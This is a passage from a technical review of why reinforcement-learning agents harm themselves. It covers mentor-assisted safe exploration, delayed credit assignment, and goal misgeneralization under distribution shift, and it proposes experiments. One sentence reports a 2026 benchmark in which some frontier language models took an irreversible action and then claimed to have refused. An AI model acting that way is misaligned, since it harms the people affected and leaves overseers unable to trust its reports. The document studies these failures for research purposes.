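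AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or possibly 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failure at step 100, the probability that it will never give 1 is 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent keeps to the safe action. AIXI might leave an anvil alone for the same reason, so its doing so would not be evidence that it understood what the anvil could do to its computer.

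The theorem establishes that an agent with no blind spot can still destroy itself by exploring. It does not predict what trained networks will do, because it concerns agents that explore forever and take every computable possibility seriously, whereas developers usually stop a network's exploration when training ends.

### Asking a mentor

Kosoy's solution is to let the agent hand some decisions to an advisor. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor's habits. It draws one at random and, for a while, follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If so, it lets the advisor choose. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have some minimum probability of taking the best action.

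With this help, regret grows as the planning horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows as the horizon to the power 1/4. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, regret is about 1,000 and the agent delegates about 10 times, ignoring constant factors, which can be large.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which is more likely to defer to its mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell was a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee deferred on 6.7 percent of its steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents,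 which explored until they fell into traps. However, Mentee's own choices aren't guaranteed to be safe, because it may generalize badly when it isn't deferring.

Both results require the agent to weigh explicit hypotheses, which is rarely feasible in a complicated environment. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace the hypotheses with a measure of similarity between situations. The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances. Small risks at each step lower a product much more than an average. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe at each step has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

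The central assumption is local generalization. If π(s′) is the mentor's action in situation s′, and μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation s, then

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · distance(s, s′)

Advice from a similar situation is therefore almost as safe as advice about the present one, and the constant L limits how quickly it becomes less safe as the situations differ more. In the worst cases, an agent must still either ask for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a family that is learnable in the ordinary setting without catastrophes, a simple algorithm brings both the total risk beyond the mentor's own and the rate of questions toward zero as the horizon grows.

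*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward, without resets and with infinitely many states. Regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps require about 32,000 questions in one dimension and more than 500,000 in ten. The algorithm also needs to measure perfectly how similar situations are, which nobody knows how to do for realistic inputs.

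An agent may have no mentor. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, or abstain and receive 0. They prove that always acting in the first round can lead to infinite expected regret. But if every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee low regret, because the agent cannot tell a world where acting always earns 1 from one where acting is disastrous. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar inputs, and only where the evidence does not already indicate harm. It achieves low regret for any fixed distribution of inputs, though the regret bound gets much worse with each added dimension.

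An option to abstain helps only if the agent uses it in time. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 frontier language models and found that some took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

Mentors make blind spots harder to diagnose. The agent in the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues never observes a reward. It asks for help in unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on what it has learned from the mentor's answers, so it could avoid every anvil without representing anvils, damage or itself. The mentor need not understand the danger either. Cohen and colleagues remark that a human may never perform a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognize it as dangerous if asked. Copying a mentor can therefore be safer than asking the mentor to veto bad plans. Developers of language models use a looser version of this safeguard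 when they penalize a model for straying from a base policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this safeguard has limits when the base policy is only a prediction of what a trusted agent would do.

### Supplying the missing experience

An experimenter can test whether lack of experience explains an agent's self-damage by measuring the agent's experience or by supplying what is missing. Measuring takes less work and leaves the agent unchanged. A useful log counts the visits to the harmful state, the learning updates that used those visits, and the records of them that survived. Miles's soap, for example, erased the agent's records, so a count of visits alone would have overstated its experience.

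If the count is low, the experimenter can force the agent to take the harmful action and then repair the agent. Saved states make this practical, because the agent can start closer to the harm. In the 20-choice example, an agent that starts 10 choices away reaches the harm by random play once in 1,024 attempts instead of once in about a million. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) found that restarting from saved states greatly reduced the experience its agents needed on Deep Sea with N = 50, especially when they restarted from states they were uncertain about.

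If the repair appears in the data as an ordinary event, forced exposure will also teach the agent that damage eventually heals by itself. The experimenter therefore has to cut the record before the repair, but must not mark the cut as a terminal state, because the learner would then assume that no rewards or penalties follow. The repair must also restore the agent's abilities without erasing what it has just learned. Q-learning can learn from forced actions, but a standard policy-gradient method needs a correction because it assumes that its own policy chose the actions in its data.

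Training on recordings of damage avoids hurting the agent again, but the agent can't test its own guesses on recordings, and it may use them badly. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) examines planners that learn a model of the world from recordings. These planners score each plan as if it had only one possible outcome, an average that hides occasional disasters. They also measure how close the agent is to its goal without checking whether it can still get there, so an agent that has fallen through thin ice near the goal can score better than one safely taking a detour. The same flaw would affect a plan to push an object past a hole, even though the agent is in no danger. If such a planner walks onto the ice after training on recordings of accidents, its scoring rule is enough to explain why.

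To learn from watching another agent suffer the damage, the observer has to recognize that the other agent is like itself in the relevant way, and then infer from what it saw what would happen to its own actions and observations. Failure could therefore come from poor perception or poor generalization as easily as from a blind spot. Success would be more informative than success after direct exposure, unless the programmer built in the assumption that both agents would respond alike, as Miles did for the agent that tested changes on a copy.

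### Avoiding a place without understanding the damage

Heavy exposure can lead to the opposite mistake. If an agent avoids the flask perfectly after a thousand forced drinks, an experimenter might conclude that it understands what whisky does to it, when it has only memorized the cell. Deep Sea makes such narrow learning likely because each cell has its own input to the network. Neighboring cells look no more alike than distant ones, so what the agent learns about one cell is unlikely to carry over to another.

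We can check this by changing the consequences without changing the place. Suppose the agent has learned in another room that wearing a helmet makes falling objects harmless. An agent that predicts damage should be willing to take a shortcut under falling objects once it is wearing the helmet, while one that has only stored a low value for the shortcut will keep avoiding it until it has tried the shortcut with the helmet on.

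Failing the helmet test is still not evidence of a Cartesian blind spot. An agent that stores values instead of predicting consequences would likewise keep avoiding a patch of ice after someone had spread sand on it.

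## When the harm comes long after the action

An agent can take a harmful action thousands of times and learn nothing from it if the harm comes much later. Suppose a robot overheats a motor on Monday and the motor fails on Friday. By then the robot has made thousands of other moves, and nothing in its data marks the overheating as the cause.

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each past action contributed to a later outcome. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers often confuse delay with sparsity. Rewards are sparse when few actions make any difference, as in Deep Sea, where only one sequence of choices reaches the prize. When rewards are delayed, actions may make a difference all the time, but the agent finds out late. Sometimes the outcome is already settled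 but slow to appear, as when a leak will eventually empty a battery. In other cases, the outcome depends on what the agent does next. For example, deleting a map does no harm until the agent needs to find its way.

### Credit, memory and discounting

Memory is the ability to use an old observation when choosing an action now. Credit assignment is the ability to learn from a reward now which old action produced it. Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, measure the second ability by how long the best action takes to prove itself. If Gₙ(a) is the expected reward over the next n steps after action a, the credit-assignment length is

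the smallest n for which Gₙ(best action) > Gₙ(every other action)

In the example flask grid, this length is 6 at the starting cell. The agent that drinks leads by 5 points from its second move on, and the agent that walks around overtakes it only when it reaches the gold on its sixth move.

Discounting concerns how much the agent cares about a late loss, whatever it has learned about the cause. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 50 points that comes t steps later counts as 50 × 0.99ᵗ. That is about 18 after 100 steps and 0.33 after 500. A bait worth 5 points outweighs the loss once the delay exceeds

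ln(50/5) / −ln(0.99) ≈ 229 steps

An agent that takes the bait when the loss comes 300 steps later may have correctly attributed the loss to the bait and be following its objective without error.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) shows the effect of discounting without any learning. It tested AIμ, a version of AIXI that is given a true model of its environment from the start, with a discount function that puts more weight on distant rewards as the agent ages. For about 100 steps the agent took small immediate rewards. It then alternated for a while before settling on the larger delayed reward. The delayed reward was in its model all along, although an observer might think the agent had gradually discovered it.

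### How a loss travels back to its cause

Q-learning and Sarsa learn each estimate partly from the estimate for the next state, a method called bootstrapping. The correction depends on the temporal-difference error, the gap between the new target and the old estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a harmful action starts a fixed chain of steps that ends in a loss, and the learner moves each estimate a fraction α of the way toward its target. In the first round, only the last estimate before the loss changes. In the second round, the estimate before that changes too. Information about the loss moves back one step per round, and each update passes on only a fraction of it.

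With α = 0.1 and a chain of 20 updates, the learner has absorbed half the loss after about 200 rounds. A chain of 100 updates takes about 1,000 rounds to reach the same point, and after 500 rounds the learner has absorbed less than a billionth of the loss. An experimenter who stopped there would see an agent that seemed oblivious to the damage. If the learner uses the running average from Langlois and Everitt's tables instead, where α = 1/N, later corrections count for less and less, and even the 20-update chain takes about 200 million rounds. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, prove a similar result for temporal-difference learning, showing that the number of updates needed to correct the initial error grows exponentially with the delay.

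The obvious remedy is to include more real rewards in each update before using an estimate for the rest, as Rainbow does with its three-step returns. A Monte Carlo method adds up every reward until the round ends, so it covers any delay within the round, but it also counts rewards unrelated to the action.

Zheng, Vuorio and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment*, calculate how much variance unrelated rewards add in the umbrella problem. An agent decides in the morning whether to take an umbrella, spends the day collecting unrelated rewards, and gets wet or stays dry on the way home. If each unrelated reward has variance σ², a round of T steps adds (T − 1)σ² to the variance of the total. With σ = 5 and 100 steps, the standard deviation is about 50, so a loss of 50 is about the same size as the ordinary variation between rounds. Trying each choice about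 50 times would reveal that loss fairly clearly. Revealing a loss of 5 as clearly would take about 5,000 tries of each choice.

Eligibility traces are a compromise between the two methods. The learner keeps a fading record of recent actions, and each new error updates all of them:

credit for the action at step t = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step method, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an error 100 steps after an action has about 0.2 percent of its full weight. The rule uses recency as a proxy for responsibility, and Pignatelli and colleagues warn that it reinforces whatever the agent did shortly before the outcome. In the motor example, most of the blame would fall on Friday's moves.

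### Experiments that isolate the problem

The umbrella task in the suite by Osband and colleagues varies the length of the day from 1 to 100 steps, and another version varies the number of irrelevant features the agent sees. DQN did quite well on the credit-assignment tasks, but learned nothing on a memory task longer than one step. An actor-critic agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, could remember for up to 30 steps, which was also how far back its training carried error signals. It did worse than DQN on most other tasks. An agent can therefore be good at credit assignment without being good at memory, or the reverse.

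Ni and colleagues separated the two abilities more carefully with a pair of mazes. In both, the agent walks down a long corridor and must turn toward the correct goal at the end. In the passive maze, it sees the goal's location at the start, and any step that isn't forward brings an immediate penalty, so only memory is difficult. In the active maze, that information is one cell behind the starting position, so the agent has to begin by stepping backward, and the reward for that step comes only at the end.

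Agents with a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, solved the passive maze with corridors of up to 1,500 steps but failed the active maze at 250. Agents with an LSTM, an older recurrent network, failed both at 250. The Transformer agents had enough memory for the active maze and reached the end of the corridor, so Ni and colleagues attribute the failure to credit assignment. Adding layers helped at lengths around 100, but not at 250. The networks were small and trained from scratch, so the exact limits probably don't apply to large models, but the same comparison would work for them because the mazes differ only in where the agent starts.

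Key-to-door tasks add distraction. In the version Zheng and colleagues used, the agent has 15 steps to pick up a key, 90 steps to collect apples with noisy rewards, and 15 steps to use the key to open a door worth 10 points. They compared methods under nine combinations of apple value and noise. An agent with handcrafted weights, which ignored the apples when judging the decision to pick up the key, learned fastest. An ordinary A2C agent with the best fixed λ learned more slowly. The weights were the main difference between the two agents, so this is good evidence that credit assignment was the bottleneck.

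The same study shows that a task's label can be misleading. On Osband and colleagues' discounting chain, which tests how far ahead an agent looks, learned weights reduced total regret from 3,554 to 161. On the umbrella task, the weights made almost no difference (38,050 against 38,168), so something else may have limited the agents.

Most of these tasks delay a benefit, but *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) includes one that delays a penalty. The penalty for opening the door was 1 point with a yellow key and 2 points with a red one. One agent, which learned to associate past events directly with later rewards, consistently took the yellow key. Simpler methods still have trouble with key-to-door tasks. In *Look Back* (2026), a standard technique for reducing noise scored only 40.3 percent on one, with large variation between runs.

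These agents may have failed to trace the reward to the actions that led to it, or they may have rarely found it. *Decision Transformer* (2021) separates these explanations by training every method on the same recordings of random behavior. A temporal-difference method did poorly on the key-to-door task, but methods that look back from the final outcome succeeded, so the recordings must have contained enough successes to learn from. *Contrastive Retrospection* (2022) makes the same distinction by adding more keys. An agent with a strong exploration bonus could handle one key but failed as the number grew. This is weaker evidence, because each extra key also makes a complete success rarer.

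*RUDDER* comes closest to measuring the effect of delay. In one of its tasks, a time bomb sits on a 31-by-31 grid and goes off when the round ends. Each step toward the bomb loses a little reward and each step away gains a little, but an agent that has visited the bomb has a 50 percent chance of receiving 1,000 points at the end. Arjona-Medina and colleagues varied the delay by moving the starting position, and recorded how many rounds each method needed to reach 90 percent of the best possible return. There was no discounting, so running away immediately was a mistake at every delay. Their method learns to predict the total reward of a round and credits each step with the change in that prediction. It learned faster than the alternatives at every delay, and its lead over a method with eligibility traces grew exponentially with the delay.

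### Long episodes with language models

Developers often train language-model agents with GRPO. As *Self-Credit* (2026) describes it, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives one reward. GRPO compares that reward with those of the other attempts and adjusts every turn of the attempt in the same direction. Suppose an agent deletes its own notes in turn 3 of 40 and then fails. Training makes the deletion less likely, but it also makes the agent's actions in the other 39 turns less likely. It takes many attempts for the deletion to stand out as the one thing the failures have in common.

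A mistake in turn 3 therefore gets as much blame as a mistake in turn 39, and the difficulty comes from the number of turns that share the blame. However, an action gets no blame for a loss that comes after the attempt ends. If the agent needs its notes only for next week's task, deleting them doesn't change this week's reward.

Much of the research in 2026 tries to divide the reward more finely. *AgentOPSD* (2026) credits each turn with the change it makes to the estimated chance of success. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) splits attempts at points of visible progress, partly because networks that estimate values struggle over long horizons. Finer credit is noisier, and *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the mixture of coarse and fine credit for each decision. *AgentOPSD* outperformed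 GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and the adaptive method had the highest average success rate of the methods compared on ALFWorld and a simulated web shop. These gains suggest that poor credit assignment holds back ordinary training, but they are little evidence about self-damage, because an agent can't damage itself in these simulated tasks.

Discounting also penalizes turns that change nothing in the environment. *ProCredit* (2026) calls this a "length tax". Each such turn delays all later rewards by one turn, which reduces their value by 5 percent when γ = 0.95. Models trained with this discounting took fewer turns and lost accuracy on medium and hard tasks. Checking what a command does before running it also uses a turn without changing the environment, so a model trained with heavy discounting might skip the check and damage itself more often, even if it isn't confused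 about what it is.

### Damage that destroys the evidence

Self-damage, unlike an external hazard that leaves the learner intact, can break the process the agent needs to trace the harm to its cause. Ni and colleagues note that assigning a reward to an earlier action requires some form of memory. If the damage erases the eligibility trace, a loss 20 steps later can directly update only the actions taken since the damage. The harmful action gets no direct blame, although bootstrapping may still pass some back to it. If the damage erases everything the agent has learned, as Miles's soap does, bootstrapping can't do this either.

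Corrupted value estimates can be worse than missing ones. Suppose a harmful action earns 5 points and scrambles the network, which then values the next state at 80 instead of its true value of 10. With γ = 0.99, the action's one-step target is 5 + 79.2 = 84.2 instead of 14.9, so the update makes the agent more likely to damage itself again. Damage to the reward sensor has a similar effect, because the learner records no loss when one occurs. If the damage sets the learning rate to zero, the learner may record the loss correctly and still not change.

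None of these failures is a Cartesian blind spot, since the agent never gets usable feedback. An experimenter can repair them by logging observations, actions and rewards on a separate computer that the agent can't damage, and running the updates there with an undamaged copy of the network. If the agent then learns to avoid the damage, the original failure came from broken credit assignment. Developers who train a language model on separate machines already have this protection during training, but it doesn't cover notes that a deployed agent keeps for itself.

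### Delay curves, warnings and the discount factor

A delay curve plots the number of rounds an agent takes to learn to avoid a hazard against the delay before the harm arrives. For self-damage, the hazard could be a flask that starts to randomize the agent's moves d steps after it drinks. The matching external hazard would be a patch of ice that makes the floor slippery d steps after the agent crosses it. Both versions should show a countdown so that the test doesn't depend on memory. The experimenter also has to make later losses larger to offset discounting. With γ = 0.99, a loss 100 steps away must be about 137 points to count as much as an immediate loss of 50.

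If the two curves rise together, delay is the problem and the self-damage makes no difference. If the agent is already slower to avoid the flask when the harm is immediate, delay can't explain the gap. Q-learning with a record of executed actions should produce this pattern, since its blind spot doesn't depend on delay. Curves that start together and then separate suggest that the damage is interfering with learning, and the experimenter should repeat the test with the updates running on another computer.

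Another way to remove the delay is to give an immediate warning, such as a penalty similar to the pain-like rewards people proposed for AIXI. But adding a penalty alone changes which behavior is best. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, without discounting, moving rewards to different times leaves the optimal policies unchanged as long as every round keeps the same total. So the experimenter can subtract 50 points at the moment of drinking and add them back when the original loss arrives. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a delay of 100 steps, the experimenter should subtract 18.3 points immediately and add back 50 later.

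If the agent still drinks when the penalty is immediate, delay isn't the cause. If it stops, the result is ambiguous, because even a Q-learner with a blind spot learns from a penalty that comes with the drink. A warning light that carries no reward is a more informative test. A network can learn from the last few steps before the loss that "light on" is a bad sign, and apply this as soon as the light comes on, so it needs a chain of only a few updates instead of 100. But the light shouldn't help a Q-learner that ignores its own stumbling. The row of flasks in Leike and colleagues' grid was a similar signal, and it didn't stop the Q-learning agent from drinking.

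Raising the discount factor tests whether the agent harms itself because it discounts the future too heavily. A loss of 50 points 500 steps away counts as about 30 at γ = 0.999, compared with 0.33 at γ = 0.99. If the agent now refuses a 5-point bait that it used to take, it was probably following its objective before. But the change also affects learning. A steady reward of 1 point per step is worth 1,000 instead of 100, so the same loss is a smaller part of what the agent has to estimate. Low discount factors can also make learning difficult, and *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests whether this is because they bring the values of different actions too close together. In a small grid, the experimenter can compute the best policy for each discount factor and compare the agent's behavior with it.

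Credit assignment can also be ruled out if the agent's own estimates are right. Before the agent acts, the experimenter can read off the value it assigns to the harmful action, then compare this with the average discounted return that follows. If the two agree and the agent takes the action anyway, it has attributed the harm correctly, and the cause lies in its objective or in how it chooses actions. If the estimate is too high even when the harm is immediate, the rewards have little noise, the learner is intact and the agent has learned to avoid the matching ice, then neither delay nor lost evidence explains the error. The remaining candidate is a learning rule that assumes the agent will go on acting as if undamaged.

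## When the test differs from the training

An agent that has learned to avoid a hazard may still harm itself after its surroundings change. It had enough experience and prompt feedback, but only in the situations it trained on. This distribution shift can affect what the agent observes, as when a flask comes in a new color, or what its actions do, as when a dry floor becomes slippery. By definition, a Cartesian blind spot persists under familiar conditions, so a failure that appears only after a shift isn't evidence of one.

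### A bridge moved by one cell

In the lava grid of Leike and colleagues, moving the bridge by one cell made trained agents fail. After a million training steps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points per round in the test grid and A2C averaged −78.5. The scoring is the same as in the flask grid, so an agent that bumps into a wall for a whole round ends with −100. Some agents did that, and others ran straight at the lava.

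The agents received the contents of every cell as input, so they had enough information to find the bridge. But one fixed route had worked in every training round, so training did not require them to learn anything more general. Leike and colleagues deliberately trained on a single layout. If the agents had practiced with many bridge positions, the test would have been another example of the same kind and would not have required strong generalization.

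AI Safety Gridworlds suggests two ways to pass the lava test. An agent could sense the lava and react to it, or it could follow the route that stays farthest from the lava in the training grid, which leaves a margin in case the lava moves. An agent that takes the cautious route would survive without detecting the change.

### Easier games, lower scores

The lava result is from 2017 and comes from small networks that saw only one layout. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, found that longer training in richer environments often doesn't solve the problem. They tested agents that had trained for 200 million frames on Atari games, using about 30 altered versions of 17 games. Most of the changes made the game easier or affected only its colors.

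The six algorithms that learn from pixels lost between 0.5 and 1.4 points on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional game tester scores 1. IMPALA lost the least and still averaged above the human level. The table compares the policy-gradient method PPO with people who played the same versions.

| Game and change | PPO, original → altered | People, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, dangers removed | 13,525 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
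| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | 18 → −15 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing, player colored red | 99 → −1 | −3 → −1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 997 → 674 |

In the study, 128 people each practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the altered version for 15 minutes each. Average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly on Bank Heist and fell clearly on Ms. Pac-Man. Everyone played the altered version last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. People also already knew what a car is, and they were much weaker players than the agents to begin with. None of this explains why an agent that can cross a busy road fails when the traffic stops.

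The Kangaroo result is harder to interpret. The player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo, so removing the monkeys also removed a source of points. Delfosse and colleagues note that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. We can't tell from a score of 0 whether the agent had forgotten how to climb or had never learned to head for the baby.

Later work confirms the pattern and explains part of it. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the games in software that is easy to modify and found that PPO's scores also drop under a wider range of changes. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) found that agents given objects' positions on the screen lost 30 percent of their score on altered Atari games, while agents given positions relative to a central object, usually the player's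 own character, lost 4 percent.

The gains in generalization depended on choosing a central object that mattered for the agent's decisions, whether or not it was the agent's body. In table football, that object was the ball. The gains are therefore not evidence that an agent generalizes better once it has a representation of itself. The method also assumes that the software can always locate the central object. Damage to a robot's position sensor would violate that assumption.

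### Losing a skill or pursuing the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail after a shift. It may lose its competence, as the agents that bumped into a wall in the lava grid did, or it may stay competent but pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The paper calls the second failure goal misgeneralization.

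The main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate has to be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The paper suggests that this small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at staying alive.

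Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept going right in all 114 cases, although its own value estimates were highest just before the wall. The part of the network that chose actions had learned to go right, the part that estimated values had learned to assign high value to the wall, and neither had learned to treat the coin as the goal. An experimenter who uses an agent's value estimates to explain why it damaged itself should therefore check that the agent acts on them.

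They also tested a formal way to separate the two failures, which compares the probability of the agent's path if it were pursuing some goal with the path's probability under an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that had memorized its moves and got lost. The method needs a list of possible goals, and the computation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

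The same distinction applies to self-damage. An agent that trained on apples and walks straight to a flask has kept its skill but generalized its goal badly. A second agent may walk into the flask by mistake because the walls have moved. More navigation practice would help the second agent, but the first would only reach the flask sooner.

### How much variety is enough

More varied training often reduces goal misgeneralization. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

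Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a little variety may not be enough. Suppose the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, and only a fraction α of training levels distinguishes the intended goal from a simpler substitute. An agent that always pursues the substitute then loses at most α on average:

average loss ≤ (1 − α) · 0 + α · 1 = α

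If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible return, it may stop at this agent whenever α ≤ ε. For example, if the agent can damage itself in only one training round in 1,000, ignoring the danger loses it at most 0.001 of its return per round on average, and training may never correct it.

In two tasks, agents trained on randomly drawn mazes kept misgeneralizing until about 10 percent of the levels separated the goals. In a third task, the threshold was about 1 percent. Another method uses an adversary to select the levels where the agent's return is furthest below the best possible. In a task where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner, every version of this method succeeded when 1 percent of the levels separated the goals. The method worked less well in a task with keys and chests, where one version estimated the best possible return incorrectly and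 did worse than random selection.

Behavior after a shift can be orderly and still hard to guess in advance. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find one object in a maze, or two different objects in successive stages, and then gave them a choice between objects in 276 test environments. A single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73 percent of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. An agent rewarded early in training for collecting bottles might therefore keep some of that preference after later training on other tasks.

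Brown and Young's agents usually responded more to shape than to color. Langosco and colleagues saw the opposite in an agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. An experimenter who changes a flask's color therefore can't assume the agent will still treat it as a flask. A change between training and test can also leave a skill intact but unused. For example, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a specially prepared language model on questions with one label, and its accuracy on identical questions with another label fell from 0.40 to 0.

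### Damage creates unfamiliar situations

Self-damage can keep producing situations the agent has never seen, whereas moving a bridge changes the world only once. A cracked camera distorts every later image, a weak motor changes the effect of every command, and a corrupted policy leads the agent to places it would not otherwise go. An agent that is better at avoiding damage in training also gets less practice at coping with it.

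This lack of practice can also make the agent worse at avoiding damage. A network that has rarely been in a damaged state estimates its value from similar intact states. If a robot with a burned-out motor sees the same corridor as before, its estimate may be almost as high as for an intact robot. It may then burn out the motor for a small bonus, as if it had a blind spot. More training can distinguish the two, because starting a few hundred rounds with the motor already broken should correct a bad estimate, whereas Q-learning with a record of executed actions would keep the same error.

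Experimenters should therefore score avoidance and recovery separately. Suppose a robot can make 100 deliveries a day when intact and 40 when damaged, if it adapts well. One robot damages itself every morning, adapts well and makes 40 deliveries a day. Another damages itself on 60 percent of mornings and makes no deliveries on those days, so it also averages 40. The first robot needs to learn only avoidance, but the second needs to learn both avoidance and recovery.

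To measure avoidance, the experimenter starts with an intact agent and counts how often it takes the harmful action when a safe one is worth more. To measure recovery, the experimenter imposes the damage and records what the agent earns afterward. This way, agents that never damage themselves get a recovery score too. Derstroff and colleagues measure robustness by

retained performance = (altered return − minimum return) / (original return − minimum return)

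This formula can understate how well a damaged agent has adapted, because even perfect adaptation may not restore its original return. The denominator should therefore use the best return possible after the damage instead of the original return. If a robot made 100 deliveries before the damage and now makes 30 out of a possible 40, with a minimum of 0, it retains 30 percent of its original performance but achieves 75 percent of what is still possible. In a small grid, the experimenter can compute the best possible return. In a larger environment, the experimenter can estimate it from the return of an agent that trained with the damage from the start.

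A low recovery score is evidence of a Cartesian blind spot only if it persists after the agent has practiced with the damage. Even then, the agent's learning rule may be unable to adapt, as with the inverted levers in Langlois and Everitt's experiment.

### Changing the look, the effect or the source

Suppose an agent has learned to avoid the whisky, and the experimenter replaces the flask with a mushroom that randomizes the agent's moves in the same way. The agent can't be expected to refuse the first mushroom if it knows nothing about mushrooms. The experimenter can supply a clue, such as a warning mark that all harmful objects carried in training, or count how many mushrooms the agent eats before it learns to avoid them. If it needed 500 drinks to learn about the flask but only 20 mushrooms, it has carried something over, which might be knowledge of the damage or only a habit of avoiding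 objects that give a bonus.

The reverse test keeps an object's appearance and changes its effect, for example by filling the flask with water or making an apple randomize the agent's moves. *JAXtari* makes such tests easy, because a few lines of code can redraw an object or turn a bonus into a penalty. An agent that avoids a flask of water may be reacting to its appearance, but it also can't learn that the flask is now harmless without drinking from it. The experimenter should make the agent drink a few times and measure how quickly its behavior changes.

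Both tests need a matching test with an external hazard. For the mushroom, this could be an unfamiliar oil slick that makes the floor just as unreliable. If the agent learns about both equally fast, unfamiliarity explains its early mistakes. If it learns to avoid the oil but keeps eating mushrooms, the failure is specific to self-damage, provided the two were equally unfamiliar and equally harmful.

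Training on many hazards tests whether the gap comes from narrow training. The experimenter should hold back a whole kind of damage, since varying the position and color of a single flask is not enough. For example, agents could train on hazards that randomize moves, reverse the steering or dim the camera, then be tested on one that slows them down. A second group of agents should get equally varied external hazards, also with one kind held back. The results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest making these hazards common in training, since 1 percent of rounds was too few in two of their three tasks.

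### Checking that two changes are equally novel

The simplest check is to count how many pixels change. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. One change recolored the bricks and the other the score display and the wall above, so that each affected a similar number of pixels.

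However, the number of pixels changed can be a poor guide to how much a change will hurt an agent. In Delfosse and colleagues' tests, coloring all the bricks red left PPO's Breakout score about the same (391 before and 413 after), while coloring the paddle and ball red reduced it to 4, even though the bricks cover far more of the screen. The ball's new color could explain the drop without any special weakness for changes to the paddle, which is the agent's body in the game, because an agent has to track the ball to play at all but can ignore the color of the bricks. Agents that received simple masks showing where objects were, instead of colors, scored 259 before the change and 256 after it, so the problem was in recognizing the objects rather than in controlling the paddle.

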